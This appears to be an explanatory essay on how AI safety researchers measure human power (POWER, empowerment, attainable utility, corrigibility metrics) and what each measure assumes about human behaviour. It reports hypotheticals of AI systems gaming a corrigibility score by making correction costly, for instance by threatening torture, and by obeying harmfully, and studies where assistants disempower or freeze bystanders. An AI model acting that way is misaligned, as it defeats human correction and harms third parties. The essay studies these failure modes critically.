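# Modelling Human Behaviour When Measuring Human Power

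## Human power and the human policy inside it

In AI safety research, human power means a person's ability to achieve the wide range of goals they might have. Some researchers propose AI systems that increase this power, or that carry out another task without reducing it. This approach is attractive because it doesn't require information about what people actually want. The system would still have to estimate what people could achieve if they wanted to, which requires a model of how a person would act on each possible goal.

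Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher who posts online as TurnTrout, described a case in a short talk that shows how much depends on this account. A dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. Most people would say you have very little power, yet one formal measure, the average of the best results obtainable for many different goals, is probably still high. Turner reasons that human brains are not secure systems, so some strange series of movements would probably incapacitate every soldier looking at you. The best plan for nearly any goal would begin with those movements. One reader of the transcript found this hard to believe, and a reply brought up epilepsy. The point survives some doubt about the biology, because the measure would count such movements if they existed, even though nobody in that position could find them.

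### Attainable utility

The person and the AI act in the same world. A state is a full description of that world at one moment. An action is something the person or the AI can do in a state, and their actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing an agent's action in each situation, possibly with some randomness. A goal, written P, gives a score to each way things could turn out. In the simplest case, the score is 1 if some condition comes about and 0 otherwise. The value of a policy for a goal is the average score it would get from a given starting state.

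What remains is the link between a person's goals and their behaviour. The human policy function, pol, is a map from a goal to the policy the person would follow if they had that goal. If P is a hot meal by seven, pol(P) is whatever this person would do about dinner, burnt onions included. The attainable utility of P is then

V_P(pol(P), AI policy)

or in words, the value the person can expect for P when they follow pol for it and the AI follows its own policy. P occurs twice in the expression. As a subscript it scores the outcome, and inside pol it steers the person. It does not occur in the AI's policy, because the AI has not learned which goal the person has.

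Computing this quantity requires fixing pol first. Suppose P is to open a safe with a four-digit code in one try. If pol returns the best of all possible policies, the person types the correct code, because typing those four digits is one of the possible policies, and the attainable utility is 1. If pol returns random typing, the attainable utility is 1 in 10,000. If it returns the policy of someone who remembers the first three digits and guesses the last, the attainable utility is 0.1. The safe, the goal and the AI are the same in all three calculations. A power figure summarises many such values, one per goal, so it also depends on the choice of pol.

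Heitzig and Potham (2026) acknowledge this dependence in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their AI, which they call a "robot", has no beliefs about what people actually want. It needs a model of how the world works and a model of how people behave given their goals. Heitzig and Potham treat the behaviour model as an input that someone else supplies. In that model, people react to what the robot has done so far, as far as the state of the world records it, but not to the robot's policy, which they cannot observe.

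People may not divide neatly into a goal and a procedure for pursuing it. Daniel Filan raised this objection with Turner after the talk, using the example of a program that has learned to play an Atari game. The program may have a goal somewhere in its neural network, but there is no obvious place to insert a different one. Turner granted that the split might not be literally true of a person, but defended it as a useful abstraction. He also accepted that anyone implementing the idea would have to worry about the problem. Every measure of human power that uses pol relies on this idealisation, however competent the modelled person is.

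### From many goals to one number

The simpler summary is a weighted average of the attainable utility of each goal. Turner's measure in the soldier case has this form, but uses the best possible policy instead of pol. The weights need justification, because putting a heavy weight on odd goals, such as wanting to be able to do nothing, would change what counts as power. For worlds with finitely many states, Turner draws goals from a distribution that favours none of them, for instance by giving each state an independent random reward.

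Heitzig and Potham count in bits instead. A goal, for them, is a set of states that the person would like the world to be in. Their capability figure C for a goal is 1 if the world is already in such a state. Otherwise it is the expected capability at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor a little below 1, and it is 0 if the world comes to an end state with the goal unmet. So C is a chance of success that shrinks with delay: at a discount factor of 0.99, a certain success ten steps away counts as about 0.90. The person's power is

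log2 of the sum, over all goals, of C raised to the power zeta

where zeta is a number above 1. Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of axioms. A person who can bring about any one of k goals for certain has log2 k bits of power, so each doubling of the goals they can count on adds one bit.

A small example illustrates both summaries. A person with a free evening and a well-stocked workshop might want any one of four things. The example uses invented probabilities, ignores the discount, and sets zeta to 2.

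| Goal | Optimal human | Real person | Real person's chance, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a bicycle tyre | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Put up a shelf | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Rewire a lamp | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Repair a mechanical watch | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Average | 1 | 0.55 | |
| Power in bits | log2 4 = 2 | log2 1.54 = about 0.62 | |

Both columns describe the same workshop with the same tools. The optimal human, who follows the best possible policy for every goal, has four goals available, while the real person has the equivalent of about one and a half. The real person scores 55% of the optimal figure on the average but only 31% in bits, because squaring shrinks the contribution of unreliable goals the most. The watch, for example, adds 0.025 to the average and almost nothing to the figure in bits.

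Zeta sets how much reliability should count. Someone who can achieve two of four goals for certain and the other two not at all has the same average success rate, 0.5, as someone with an even chance at each. With zeta at 2, the first person has 1 bit of power and the second has none. Heitzig and Potham choose 2 on grounds of symmetry. If each of the four goals has a one-in-four chance whatever the person does, the formula gives minus 2 bits, the mirror image of the optimal human's plus 2. (In their full measure every state must satisfy at least one goal, which keeps a person's power from going below zero.) The symmetry argument rests on neatness rather than on evidence about how people weigh reliable options against unreliable ones. The choice matters because the real person's power in the workshop rises to about 1.14 bits as zeta falls towards 1, while the optimal human's stays at 2.

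In practice nobody has a table of success chances for every goal, so a modeller needs a rule that generates them, and two simple rules are common. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better actions more often but not always. The probability of each action is proportional to e raised to beta times its value, so a beta of 0 gives random choice and an infinite beta gives optimal choice. Give this person four buttons, one for each of four goals, and a beta of 2, and they press the right button about 71% of the time, which comes to roughly 1.02 bits. Under the other rule, called an epsilon-greedy policy, the person takes the best action except in a fixed fraction of cases, epsilon, when they pick at random. They slip equally often however serious the mistake would be, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person makes serious mistakes less often.

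Empowerment is an older measure that does not depend on goals. It is the most information that an agent's choice of action can carry about the state that follows, also measured in bits. A person with four buttons that open four different doors has 2 bits of empowerment, even if they do not know which button opens which door. Empowerment is hard to compute, and *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes proxies that designers of assistive agents have used, such as the spread of the end states that a person would reach by acting at random.

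### What an AI does with the number

An assistive agent tries to raise a person's power or to help with their goals. The robot that Heitzig and Potham design predicts the states that could follow each available action and calculates people's long-term power in each state, giving extra weight to those who have least. It picks higher-scoring actions more often but does not always take the top one. Heitzig and Potham avoid full maximisation because the model may be wrong and because their measure of power almost certainly leaves out something that matters. If the behaviour model is wrong, the robot will favour actions that help the modelled person and may do little for the real one.

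An impact-penalised agent has some other task, such as crossing a room, and is penalised for changing what can be achieved. The best-known version, attainable utility preservation, penalises changes in the agent's own abilities, compared with doing nothing. On the podcast AXRP, Filan said that a broken vase seems to be the owner's loss more than the robot's, and asked whether the method uses the robot's abilities because they are easier to specify. Turner said that this was a big part of the reason. He did not know how to handle the tricky problems raised by quantifying what a human can do, and he hoped that a robot that stays correctable and able to do the right thing would protect the human's interests indirectly.

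A designer can also use power as a limit, requiring that it never fall below its starting level while the AI pursues something else. Heitzig and Potham mention this option and warn that it may be impossible to satisfy. A limit on any summary figure also allows gains on some goals to offset losses on others. If an AI moved the chances in the workshop from 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 to 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the average would rise to 0.625 and the power to 1.17 bits, but a person who wanted to repair the watch would no longer have any chance of doing so. Non-obstruction rules this out by requiring that switching on the AI not lower the person's attainable utility for any goal in a chosen set. Each goal is checked separately, but every check still depends on pol.

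### Why the modelled person is usually optimal

The usual choice for pol is the best possible policy for every goal, which is reasonable because it requires no assumptions about human psychology. The world, the goal and the AI's policy together determine the best policy, so the modeller doesn't have to estimate an error rate or describe a person's memory or attention span. A Boltzmann-rational model, by contrast, needs a value for beta, and the modeller has to justify it.

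Optimality is also well defined. Once the modeller fixes the AI's policy, the AI becomes part of the person's surroundings, and the person faces an ordinary decision problem with one decision-maker. A finite problem of this kind always has a best value, and if several policies achieve it, the power figure is the same whichever one the modeller picks. The realistic alternative, which considers only the policies a person is able to find, is much less well defined. When Ben Pace asked Turner (TurnTrout) how to identify those policies, Turner suggested limiting the information or search time available to a human-level algorithm, but said he had no clean answer yet.

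Standard methods can compute optimal values. In a world whose episodes end, dynamic programming starts from the final states, where the scores are known, and works backwards, giving each earlier state the value of its best action. Where the world is too large to go through state by state, reinforcement learning approximates the same values by trial and error. Either way, the modeller solves one problem per goal and then applies the summary. Optimal values are also mathematically convenient, and Turner used them to prove results about when agents with very different goals tend to seek power.

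This convenience has a drawback, and Turner gave one example of it on AXRP. If two people both play chess badly, each could certainly win by playing perfectly against the way the other plays, so each has full power to win a game that only one of them can win. In preliminary work with Jacob Stavrianos on games where the players' payoffs add up to a constant, he found that the players' total power exceeds that constant unless each is already playing as well as possible against the others. Their total power shrinks as they improve.

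Turner called optimal policies "pretty unrealistic" as a description of real settings. Power calculated under an optimal policy is still an upper bound on a real person's power, since no one does better than the best policy. But assistive agents and impact-penalised agents act on changes in power, and the change in this upper bound does not limit, from above or below, how much a real person's power has changed.

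## Which policies count as within a person's reach

A person faces a door that opens with a six-digit code they don't know. The keypad locks permanently after three wrong tries. As with the four-digit safe, the optimal human types the right code on the first try, so the attainable utility of opening the door is 1. A real person who tries three different codes has a three-in-a-million chance of opening it.

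The two figures come from doing the same two operations in a different order:

- find the best policy for each code, then average over the codes: 1
- average each policy's success over the codes, then take the best policy: 3 in 1,000,000

In the first calculation, the modeller may choose a different policy for each code. A standard model treats the optimal human this way, because their policy can depend on the full state of the world, which includes the code. In the second, the person must use one policy for all million codes, because the keypad looks the same whichever code is right. Any such policy amounts to a list of three guesses, and each list works for three codes in the million, so a cleverer person would do no better.

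In game theory, a player must choose the same move in any two situations they cannot tell apart, so the second calculation is routine. A modeller could therefore still treat the human as optimal but let them see only what the real person sees. Two other doors show the limits of this repair. One has a note beside it with a twelve-digit number, the product of two six-digit primes, and the code is the smaller prime. The person can see all the information they need, but finding the code could take tens of thousands of long divisions, and they would have little hope of doing that with a pencil in ten minutes. At the other door, the person knows the code, but the keypad resets unless they enter all six digits within a second, which they manage, say, three times in ten.

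| Door | Optimal human who sees everything | Optimal human with the person's information | Real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code unknown | 1 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |
| Code is a factor of the number on the note | 1 | 1 | close to 0 |
| Code known, one second to type it | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

Modelling a person's ignorance properly corrects the top row but not the other two, because an optimal human with limited information still reasons perfectly and carries out every action without error.

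Even the top row requires deciding what information the person has. Suppose six keys are visibly worn. Only 720 orders of those digits are possible, so three tries have a 1 in 240 chance of success. An optimal human with the person's eyesight would use the wear, while a real person may look straight at the keypad and not notice it.

### Whether you can open a safe without the combination

On AXRP, Turner supported his definition of power partly by pointing out that the French word *pouvoir* is both the noun "power" and the verb "to be able to". Philosophers have found that verb hard to define, and one of their test cases closely resembles the keypad case. *Ability and possibility* (Schwarz, 2020) describes Maisy, who wants to open a safe but does not know that the combination is 448-961-5237. It seems plain that she can't open the safe, even though she can dial 448-961-5237 and that is all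 it takes to open it.

Schwarz's solution is to distinguish two readings of "Maisy can open the safe". She can open it "effectively" because she could form the intention to dial those ten digits, and that would cause it to open. She can open it "transparently" only if she also knows which intention would open it. A measure of power based on optimal policies measures effective ability. Accessible policies, those a real person could find and carry out, are closer to transparent ability.

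In Schwarz's second case, Cyril can say digits in any order but does not know the first ten digits of pi. Schwarz treats him like the person who does not know the safe's combination, as someone who only lacks information. A power measure has to distinguish the two cases because the digits of pi, unlike the combination of a particular safe, follow from the definition of a circle. If the modeller restricts only Cyril's information, the optimal human in his place works out the digits and recites them.

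In an older analysis, G. E. Moore holds that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. This resembles pol, the human policy function. Schwarz objects that the analysis mistakes luck for ability. If the first combination Maisy would try happens to be right, she would open the safe if she tried, but arguably she still lacks the ability to open it. Pruss (2010) considers someone who has just opened a combination lock by a lucky guess, and admits that it would sound weird for them to say they opened it but weren't able to. He leans towards reading "can" as "can intentionally". We can measure power without settling this dispute if pol returns every guess the person might make with its probability, because a lucky guess is then weighted by how likely it is. If pol returns only the guess Maisy would in fact make, she scores 1 when that guess happens to be right.

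Schwarz's reading and pol disagree more sharply when a person has false beliefs. Dotty is alone in a room whose only door is unlocked, but she believes it is locked. Schwarz says that she can open it, since she would know what to do if someone told her it was possible. He ties this sense of "can" to advice. It would be reasonable to advise Dotty to open the door, but pointless to advise Maisy to open the safe. Under pol, however, Dotty might never touch the handle even if she wanted to leave, and her attainable utility for leaving would be close to zero. Pol seems better for predicting what will happen to her if nobody intervenes, while Schwarz's reading seems better for judging what she could do once someone tells her the door can be opened.

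Logicians have put the distinction between having and knowing a strategy into a form that a program can check. In *Together We Know How to Achieve* (2017) the example is a traveller at a fork who wants to reach prosperity and does not know which road leads where. She has a strategy that gets her there, and she even knows that she has one, but she does not know what it is. Jamroga and van der Hoek, whose work *Intelligence in Strategic Games* (2019) cites on this point, likewise separate knowing that you have a suitable strategy from knowing the strategy. At the original keypad there are three statements to compare:

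- There is a policy that opens the door.
- The person knows that there is a policy that opens the door.
- There is a policy that the person knows will open the door.

The first two statements are true and the third is false. But in logics of this family, a person knows whatever holds in every situation they cannot rule out. The number on the note has the same prime factors in all of those situations, so the third statement is true in these logics at that door, even if the person can't do the arithmetic.

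### Strategies that are too hard to work out

Excluding such cases means limiting computation itself. *Computationally Feasible Strategies* (Dima and Jamroga, 2023) shows why with a coffee machine. Alice and then Bob make a series of choices between "request" and "skip", one for each cup. The machine counts the requests, looks up the Fibonacci number in that position (each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it), and writes it in binary. Each digit decides whether one cup gets sugar. Bob's cup depends on the last digit, so he gets sugar if the number is odd. Both see every choice.

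Bob has a strategy that always works. He skips until his final choice, works out whether the Fibonacci number for the current count is odd, and requests sugar only if it is even. The work grows exponentially with the number of cups if he uses the straightforward method. But every third Fibonacci number is even, and if Bob knows this, he only has to check whether the count is divisible by three. He would press the same buttons with either method, but on a large machine he could finish in time only with the second. Whether a person could carry out a policy therefore depends on the methods they know, not only on what the policy has them do in each situation.

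An earlier approach limits the length of a strategy, on the grounds that people need plans that are easy to find, remember and use. Dima and Jamroga think such limits are arbitrary, because there is no clear reason why a coffee recipe of ten symbols should be simple enough and one of eleven too complex. They instead limit how fast the work may grow as the machine becomes more sophisticated, and they prove that agents restricted to polynomial time can achieve strictly less than agents allowed exponential time. One drawback is that no algorithm can decide in every case whether agents have an ability of this kind, even for severely restricted inputs. Another is that a growth rate describes a whole family of machines, so it provides little information about one person in front of one machine, which is what a power figure has to describe.

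Length limits also fail to exclude the winning policy at the keypad, which is only six digits long. They need to be combined with limits on information, as in *Natural Strategic Ability under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, 2019). Even under both limits, the policy for opening the door with the note still counts as within the person's reach, because the right prime is short and the number beside the keypad determines it. The policy is inaccessible because it is hard to find. Search is hard for computers too: according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026), the practical bottleneck in checking these logics is searching for a bounded strategy that works. A positive result shows only that such a strategy exists.

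### Why optimal power is high almost everywhere

A keypad has a million possible codes, but a computer keyboard allows far more possible inputs. At five characters a second, a program of 10,000 characters takes about 33 minutes to type. The optimal human at a networked computer types whichever program of that length best serves the goal, without having to think of it first. For many goals, from getting rich to designing a drug, at least one of those programs would probably accomplish most of what is needed. Optimal power then saturates, meaning it is near its maximum for nearly anyone with a network connection, whether a student, a prisoner or a head of government.

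Suppose two people each have internet access and a thousand possible goals. The first has no training or savings and would succeed at any given goal 10% of the time. The second has both and would succeed 50% of the time. The optimal human would succeed, say, 98% of the time in the first person's place and 99% in the second's. Under the bit formula, with zeta at 2 as before, the real people have about 3.3 and 8.0 bits of power, while the optimal human would have 9.91 and 9.94 in their places. Using the optimal human's success rates therefore shrinks the difference between the two people from more than four and a half bits to 0.03.

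The chances are invented, and the argument assumes a world where a few keystrokes can have very large effects. In a small simulated grid where the person can only step in four directions, optimal power may vary a good deal from square to square, so experiments in such grids can miss the problem. Some goals also take years however good the program is, and a measure that discounts delay will account for that. Restricting the person's information also helps, since they could no longer type a stranger's password, but it doesn't rule out programs that an ideal reasoner could write from public knowledge. Those programs may be enough to keep the figure near its ceiling.

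The example of the soldiers in Turner's talk raises the same difficulty without a computer. At that talk, Rob Miles also asked how power changes over time. Someone in a box who can think of a good plan for getting out already seems to have the power that lies outside, so he asked how leaving the box could add to it. TurnTrout called this the big issue with defining power by optimal value. An agent with consistent beliefs does not expect to gain power on average, though events can surprise it. If escape is too hard for you, or you think it is, and then someone lets you out, you will think you have gained a lot of power. Under the optimal-value definition, the optimal human outside the keypad door also gains nothing from learning the code.

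### A human-level algorithm in place of the best policy

Turner's remedy keeps the average over goals but changes how the policy for each goal is chosen. He imagines a learning algorithm of roughly human level that takes a history of observations and a goal, and returns a policy. A person's power is that algorithm's average success across goals in their situation. The algorithm wouldn't produce the twitches that would disable the soldiers, because they are not "cognitively accessible", so the person counts as disempowered.

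Ben Pace, who had asked how to identify the policies within a person's reach, thought that much depended on the notion of attainability. He saw the same problem for AI systems, which might eventually become able to find ways of taking far more control of the world. TurnTrout replied that one could take an algorithm about as intelligent as a human, by the Legg–Hutter metric or a more common-sense measure, and give it many different reward functions. The Legg–Hutter metric scores an agent by its performance across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones.

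His suggested limits, on the algorithm's information and on its search time, correspond to two of the gaps at the doors. Limiting search time works much like capping how many steps ahead the algorithm plans. Neither limit covers clumsy fingers, which the modeller would have to include in the description of the person's body. Two algorithms with equal general intelligence scores could still differ in whether they include the fact about Fibonacci numbers, and only the one that includes it would get sugar from a large machine. A typical human may be a good enough model for an account of what people mean by power, but estimating a particular person's power requires information about that person's knowledge and habits.

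### Taking the maximum over accessible policies

Turner later built the idea of accessible policies into a measure of corrigibility, an AI's openness to correction. In his model, the person's actions can change the AI's policy, according to rules that are part of the environment. The measure is based on the mutual information between the person's policy now and the AI's policy at a chosen later time, which is the number of bits you learn about one by knowing the other. The score is the highest value this can reach under any assignment of probabilities to the policies cognitively accessible to the person. It is 2 bits if four accessible policies would each install a different policy in the AI, and 0 if the AI immediately disables correction.

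One commenter objected with the case of a person locked in a box with a computer that gives full control over the AI to anyone who enters the password. Suppose there are a million possible passwords and 1,024 settings for the AI. If the accessible set contains every password the person could type, the maximum puts all its weight on policies that begin with the right one, and the score is 10 bits. A person who guesses once at random has about 0.00003 bits of influence. This is the same problem as in the keypad example, even though this measure was supposed to take human limits into account. The commenter thought that the accessible set should probably exclude this case, but that excluding it seemed difficult.

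Defining the set of accessible policies correctly would not be enough. In another example from the same commenter, an AI accepts any instruction on condition that the person first enters a chamber where it will torture them forever. Entering a chamber takes no secret knowledge, difficult reasoning or unusual skill, so policies that involve it are accessible on any reasonable definition. The AI therefore scores as highly corrigible, even though nobody would follow these policies. The commenter also expected an AI that pursued a high score to favour such conditions, because they make corrections less likely to interfere with its later actions.

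Turner had noted other gaps himself. An AI could score well even if it did the opposite of every instruction, or killed the person just before making the change they had asked for. He told the commenter that he was offering a way to quantify one aspect of corrigibility, not a solution, and he did not consider the measure safe for a capable AI to optimise. Another commenter thought non-obstruction, which checks each goal separately, was much better at capturing what people care about.

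A maximum depends on what the best policies achieve and ignores how likely anyone is to follow them. Adding a policy to the set can raise the maximum but never lower it. Wrongly including one brilliant policy can therefore move the figure to the top of the scale, but wrongly leaving out an ordinary one usually changes it little, since similar policies remain.

The problem also arises with everyday goals. Someone wants to play a difficult piano sonata and has a piano, a teacher and two free hours a day. They have the knowledge, time and skill to practise daily for three years, which would give them a nine in ten chance of success. Like most people, they would probably give up in the first winter, so their real chance is one in ten. The best accessible policy gives an attainable utility of 0.9, while pol gives 0.1.

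The higher figure has some merit. A person who could practise and doesn't is freer than a person without a piano, and many people would call the first more powerful. Schwarz allows for something similar when he excludes intentions that a severe phobia puts out of reach, but does not treat every reluctance as an inability. But it is hard to separate what a person could do with practice from what they cannot do, and the higher figure describes a future that will probably not happen. Turner's treatment of persuasion has the same problem. He reasoned that persuasion does not lower an AI's score, because people presumably have accessible policies of ignoring it if they tried. Even if they never do ignore it, taking the maximum still counts them as able to direct the AI wherever they like.

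## What existing measures of power assume about the person

Few researchers who measure power try to list the policies a real person could find and carry out. Most assume a simpler rule for the person's behaviour, often because it makes power easier to compute. A small example shows how much these rules differ.

A lobby has four buttons. Three open the door to a garden, and the fourth opens the door to the street. Whoever goes through a door stays on the other side. The resident usually wants the garden. On 19 mornings out of 20 they press one of the three garden buttons at random, and on the other they press the street button.

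### The best policy for every goal

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, defined the measure behind Turner's example of the soldiers. They call it POWER, in capitals. For a state s it is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over reward functions R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R assigns a reward to every state, V*(s) is the expected total discounted reward from s onwards under the best policy for R, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which no action can change. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, so POWER lies between 0 and 1 if the rewards do.

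If each reward function gives the garden and the street independent, uniformly random rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal human in the lobby always goes to the better place, so POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With k places to choose from, it would be k/(k + 1). A person who chose at random would average 1/2 however many places there were. Extra options raise POWER only because the modelled person, as at the keypad, picks the best one for every goal.

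More POWER does not always mean a better position for most goals. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe two actions, one leading to a state with POWER 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER 2/3. The action leading to 3/4 is less likely to be optimal. An assistant that steered a person towards the state with more POWER would be acting against the larger share of their possible goals.

Empowerment, which does not depend on goals, is also a maximum. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write it as

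E(s) = the maximum over p of I(A; S | s)

where A is a sequence of actions, S is the state that follows the sequence, p is a probability distribution over sequences, and I is mutual information. Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity. In the lobby, the best p puts half its weight on the street button and spreads the other half over the garden buttons, which gives 1 bit.

Nobody with a goal would choose actions according to p, and Du and colleagues note that p is used only in the calculation, not to generate behaviour. The modelled person also commits to a whole sequence of actions before seeing the result of the first. Still, channel capacity, like POWER, counts actions towards a person's power even if they would not know to choose them.

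### A person who is optimal for a world without the AI

POWER describes a single decision-maker. If a human and an AI both act optimally, the modeller needs to find an equilibrium, in which each policy is the best response to the other. There may be several equilibria with different values. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, avoided this problem by having the human and the AI learn one after the other.

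Harris first draws a pair of reward functions, one for the human and one for the AI. The human learns the best policy for a world without the AI, which his experiments replace with an agent that moves at random. Harris then freezes the human's policy and lets the AI learn the best policy against it. The formula for the human's POWER has the same form as before, except that it averages over pairs of reward functions and replaces V* with the value of the frozen policy in the world with the trained AI.

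The human therefore acts optimally for the world as it was before it changed. If an AI swapped the wiring in the lobby, a frozen human who preferred the garden would press a garden button and end up in the street. They would always get the worse of the two places, so their POWER would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. An optimal human who knew about the new wiring would still have 2/3. A real resident would probably press the wrong button on the first morning and work out the change within a few days, so assuming a frozen policy exaggerates how skilled they were before the change and how rigid they are after it.

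Harris computed the POWER of a human agent and an AI agent on a three-by-three grid where they can pass through each other. With unrelated reward functions, positions that gave the AI more POWER tended to give the human less, with a correlation of about −0.5. The correlation between the agents' POWER reached zero only when their rewards had a correlation of about 0.2. With identical rewards, the human had slightly more POWER in a corner with the AI in the centre (0.921) than in the centre with the AI in a corner (0.914). That ranking is probably partly due to the order of learning, since only the AI has adapted to the other's behaviour.

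He says the setup is a useful model of the limiting case, where an AI learns far faster than people do, but not really of the period before that. It could represent a game of chess only as a human against a superintelligent opponent, which he calls a highly distorted picture of a match between equals. It is also of little use for studying imperfect information, because the AI trains with full knowledge of the relevant parts of the human's policy, while the human never considers that an AI might exist.

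### Random actions

Channel capacity is slow to compute, so Du and colleagues estimate something similar from random actions. On a small grid, their assistant simulates 1,000 trajectories and takes the logarithm of the number of different end states. For a continuous world, they use a rougher proxy, the variance of the end positions. In their main experiment, they compute it from only ten random trajectories.

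In the lobby, random presses would open both doors in any reasonably large sample, so the count would give 1 bit. The variance depends on how far apart the garden and the street are. If they were ten times as far apart, it would be a hundred times as large, even though the resident would still have the same two options. The variance also includes scatter caused by the wind, not by the resident. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy works only if noise is weak and about equally strong everywhere.

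Random actions also rarely achieve anything that takes a plan. If a third door opened only after twenty correct presses on the four buttons, a random sequence would open it about once in a trillion attempts. A resident who knew the sequence could open it every day, but the proxy would not reflect that ability.

The assumption can be wrong without doing harm. In the grid test, the simulated human headed straight for a goal, and the assistant was given neither the goal nor the human's policy. When blocks surrounded the human in the centre of the grid, an assistant that maximised empowerment got them to the goal in all 100 trials, averaging 4.8 steps. An assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates also succeeded every time, averaging 2.6 steps, but its success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was not among the candidates. Clearing a path for someone who is boxed in helps them under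 almost any policy, so the empowerment assistant's lack of information about this human's behaviour mattered little.

### The behaviour a person already shows

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, measure the choice that an agent has under its own policy. They train this agent, the leader, to pursue a goal, freeze its policy, and then train a helper to increase the leader's choice. The leader is always a program, and they assume that it is Boltzmann-rational. They define choice in three ways:

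- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader has any chance of being in after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, or how uncertain an observer would be about it, in bits.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

A Boltzmann-rational leader gives every action some probability, so discrete choice counts every state reachable in n steps, however skilled the leader is. The two entropies, entropic choice and immediate choice, do depend on habits. The resident of the lobby has an entropic choice of only 0.29 bits because they almost always end up in the garden. Their immediate choice is 1.79 bits because it counts the three garden buttons as if they led to different places. Franzmeyer and colleagues derive immediate choice for worlds in which no two actions lead to the same state, which is not true of the lobby.

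Under either entropy, someone who wanders can have more choice than someone who walks straight to what they want. In one experiment, the leader's goal was an apple at the end of a dead-end corridor, where there are few places to go. A helper with a short look-ahead stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, while one with a longer look-ahead stayed out of the way. In a foraging game, however, high choice went along with success. The leader's immediate choice averaged 55% of the maximum with a cooperative partner and 19% with one that acted at random.

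*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) keeps the mutual information of empowerment but drops the maximum. Its effective empowerment is the information that the person's current action carries about a later state when the person and the AI both follow their actual policies, summed over time with a discount. In the lobby, it equals the entropic choice of 0.29 bits. The two would differ if the doors sometimes opened at random, because entropic choice would include that uncertainty and effective empowerment would not.

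This removes the need to guess how skilled the person is, since their mistakes are already in the data. But observed behaviour reflects only the goals the person has, whereas pol also covers goals they might have had. If the resident stopped going to the street, their effective empowerment would drop to zero, even though they would still know the buttons just as well.

To connect the measure with people's goals, Myers and colleagues need a human model after all. They assume a Boltzmann-rational human whose possible reward functions cover all states evenly, in a world where every state is within reach. For a discount factor close enough to 1, they prove that

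average reward ≥ (e/β) × the square root of effective empowerment

where e is about 2.718. An assistant that raises effective empowerment therefore raises a floor under the person's average reward, though the reward itself may not rise. For a given amount of effective empowerment, the floor is lower the larger β is, so the guarantee is weakest for the most reliable people.

Myers and colleagues tested the method in the cooking game Overcooked, with a simulated partner that had learned to imitate recorded play. In a cramped kitchen, the assistant and its partner scored 91 when the assistant used this method, 69 when it acted at random and 5 when it used the method from Du and colleagues. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the human model, because the two methods also estimate their quantities in very different ways. Myers and colleagues did not test their assistant with real people,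 who they note may behave differently from the simulated partner.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) studies assistants that help write code, and replaces the person's policy with a language model's predictions. The method cuts a program at a random point and finds the longest stretch of the following text whose probability under the model stays above a threshold. The assistant learns to write that stretch and then stop. Predictable text carries little information about what comes later, so the person loses little influence by leaving it to the assistant, and can take over when there is a real decision to make. However, unpredictability is only an upper limit on influence. A typo, for example, is also hard to predict but may change nothing the programmer cares about.

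| Measure | What the modelled person does | Separate policy for each goal | Result in the lobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER (Turner and colleagues) | Follows the best policy | Yes | 2/3 |
| Human-AI POWER (Harris) | Follows the best policy for a world without the AI | Yes | 1/3 if the AI swaps the wiring |
| Channel-capacity empowerment | Uses whichever distribution of actions carries most information | No | 1 bit |
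| Random-action estimate (Du and colleagues) | Acts at random | No | 1 bit, by counting end states |
| Entropic choice (Franzmeyer and colleagues) | Follows their present policy, assumed Boltzmann-rational | No | 0.29 bits |
| Effective empowerment (Myers and colleagues) | Does what they actually do | No | 0.29 bits |
| Predictability of text (Ellis and colleagues) | Types what a language model expects | No | Does not apply |

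Only the two versions of POWER have a separate policy for each goal, as pol requires, and in both that policy is optimal for some world. The other measures avoid optimal planning by leaving out goals. Of the measures discussed so far, only Heitzig and Potham's, which takes its behaviour model from outside, can combine separate goals with a fallible person.

### When the estimate and the experiment contain different people

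An experiment can use one human model to generate behaviour and another to measure power. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025, revised July 2026) places three agents on a grid: a user, a bystander, and an assistant that works only for the user. The user and the bystander are path-planning programs. Each heads for its own goal and, after reaching it, gets a new one at a random position.

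The grids were five by five cells, with walls and movable boxes. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of assistant ability. They trained assistants with two objectives, one to maximise the user's empowerment and one to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted a bystander as disempowered if the bystander's total empowerment over an episode was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened.

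| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Taken literally, the definition counts any loss, however small. An assistant that made no real difference could therefore fall below the random one in about half the layouts by chance. This makes the figures for pushing and pulling weaker evidence than they look, but it can't explain the 96%. The layouts also aren't a sample of ordinary shared spaces, because the program that generates them places boxes around the user at the start.

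Yang and colleagues examined individual layouts to see how the bystander lost power. One assistant that could only push boxes stopped on the bystander's goal. Another never moved the box that trapped a bystander in a corner, because the user's goals never appeared there. The assistants were not trying to harm the bystander, but their objective did not include the bystander's power. When the researchers added the bystander's empowerment to the objective in a preliminary test, the user's reward fell, but the bystander's empowerment increased in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. It did not change significantly in the rest of those layouts.
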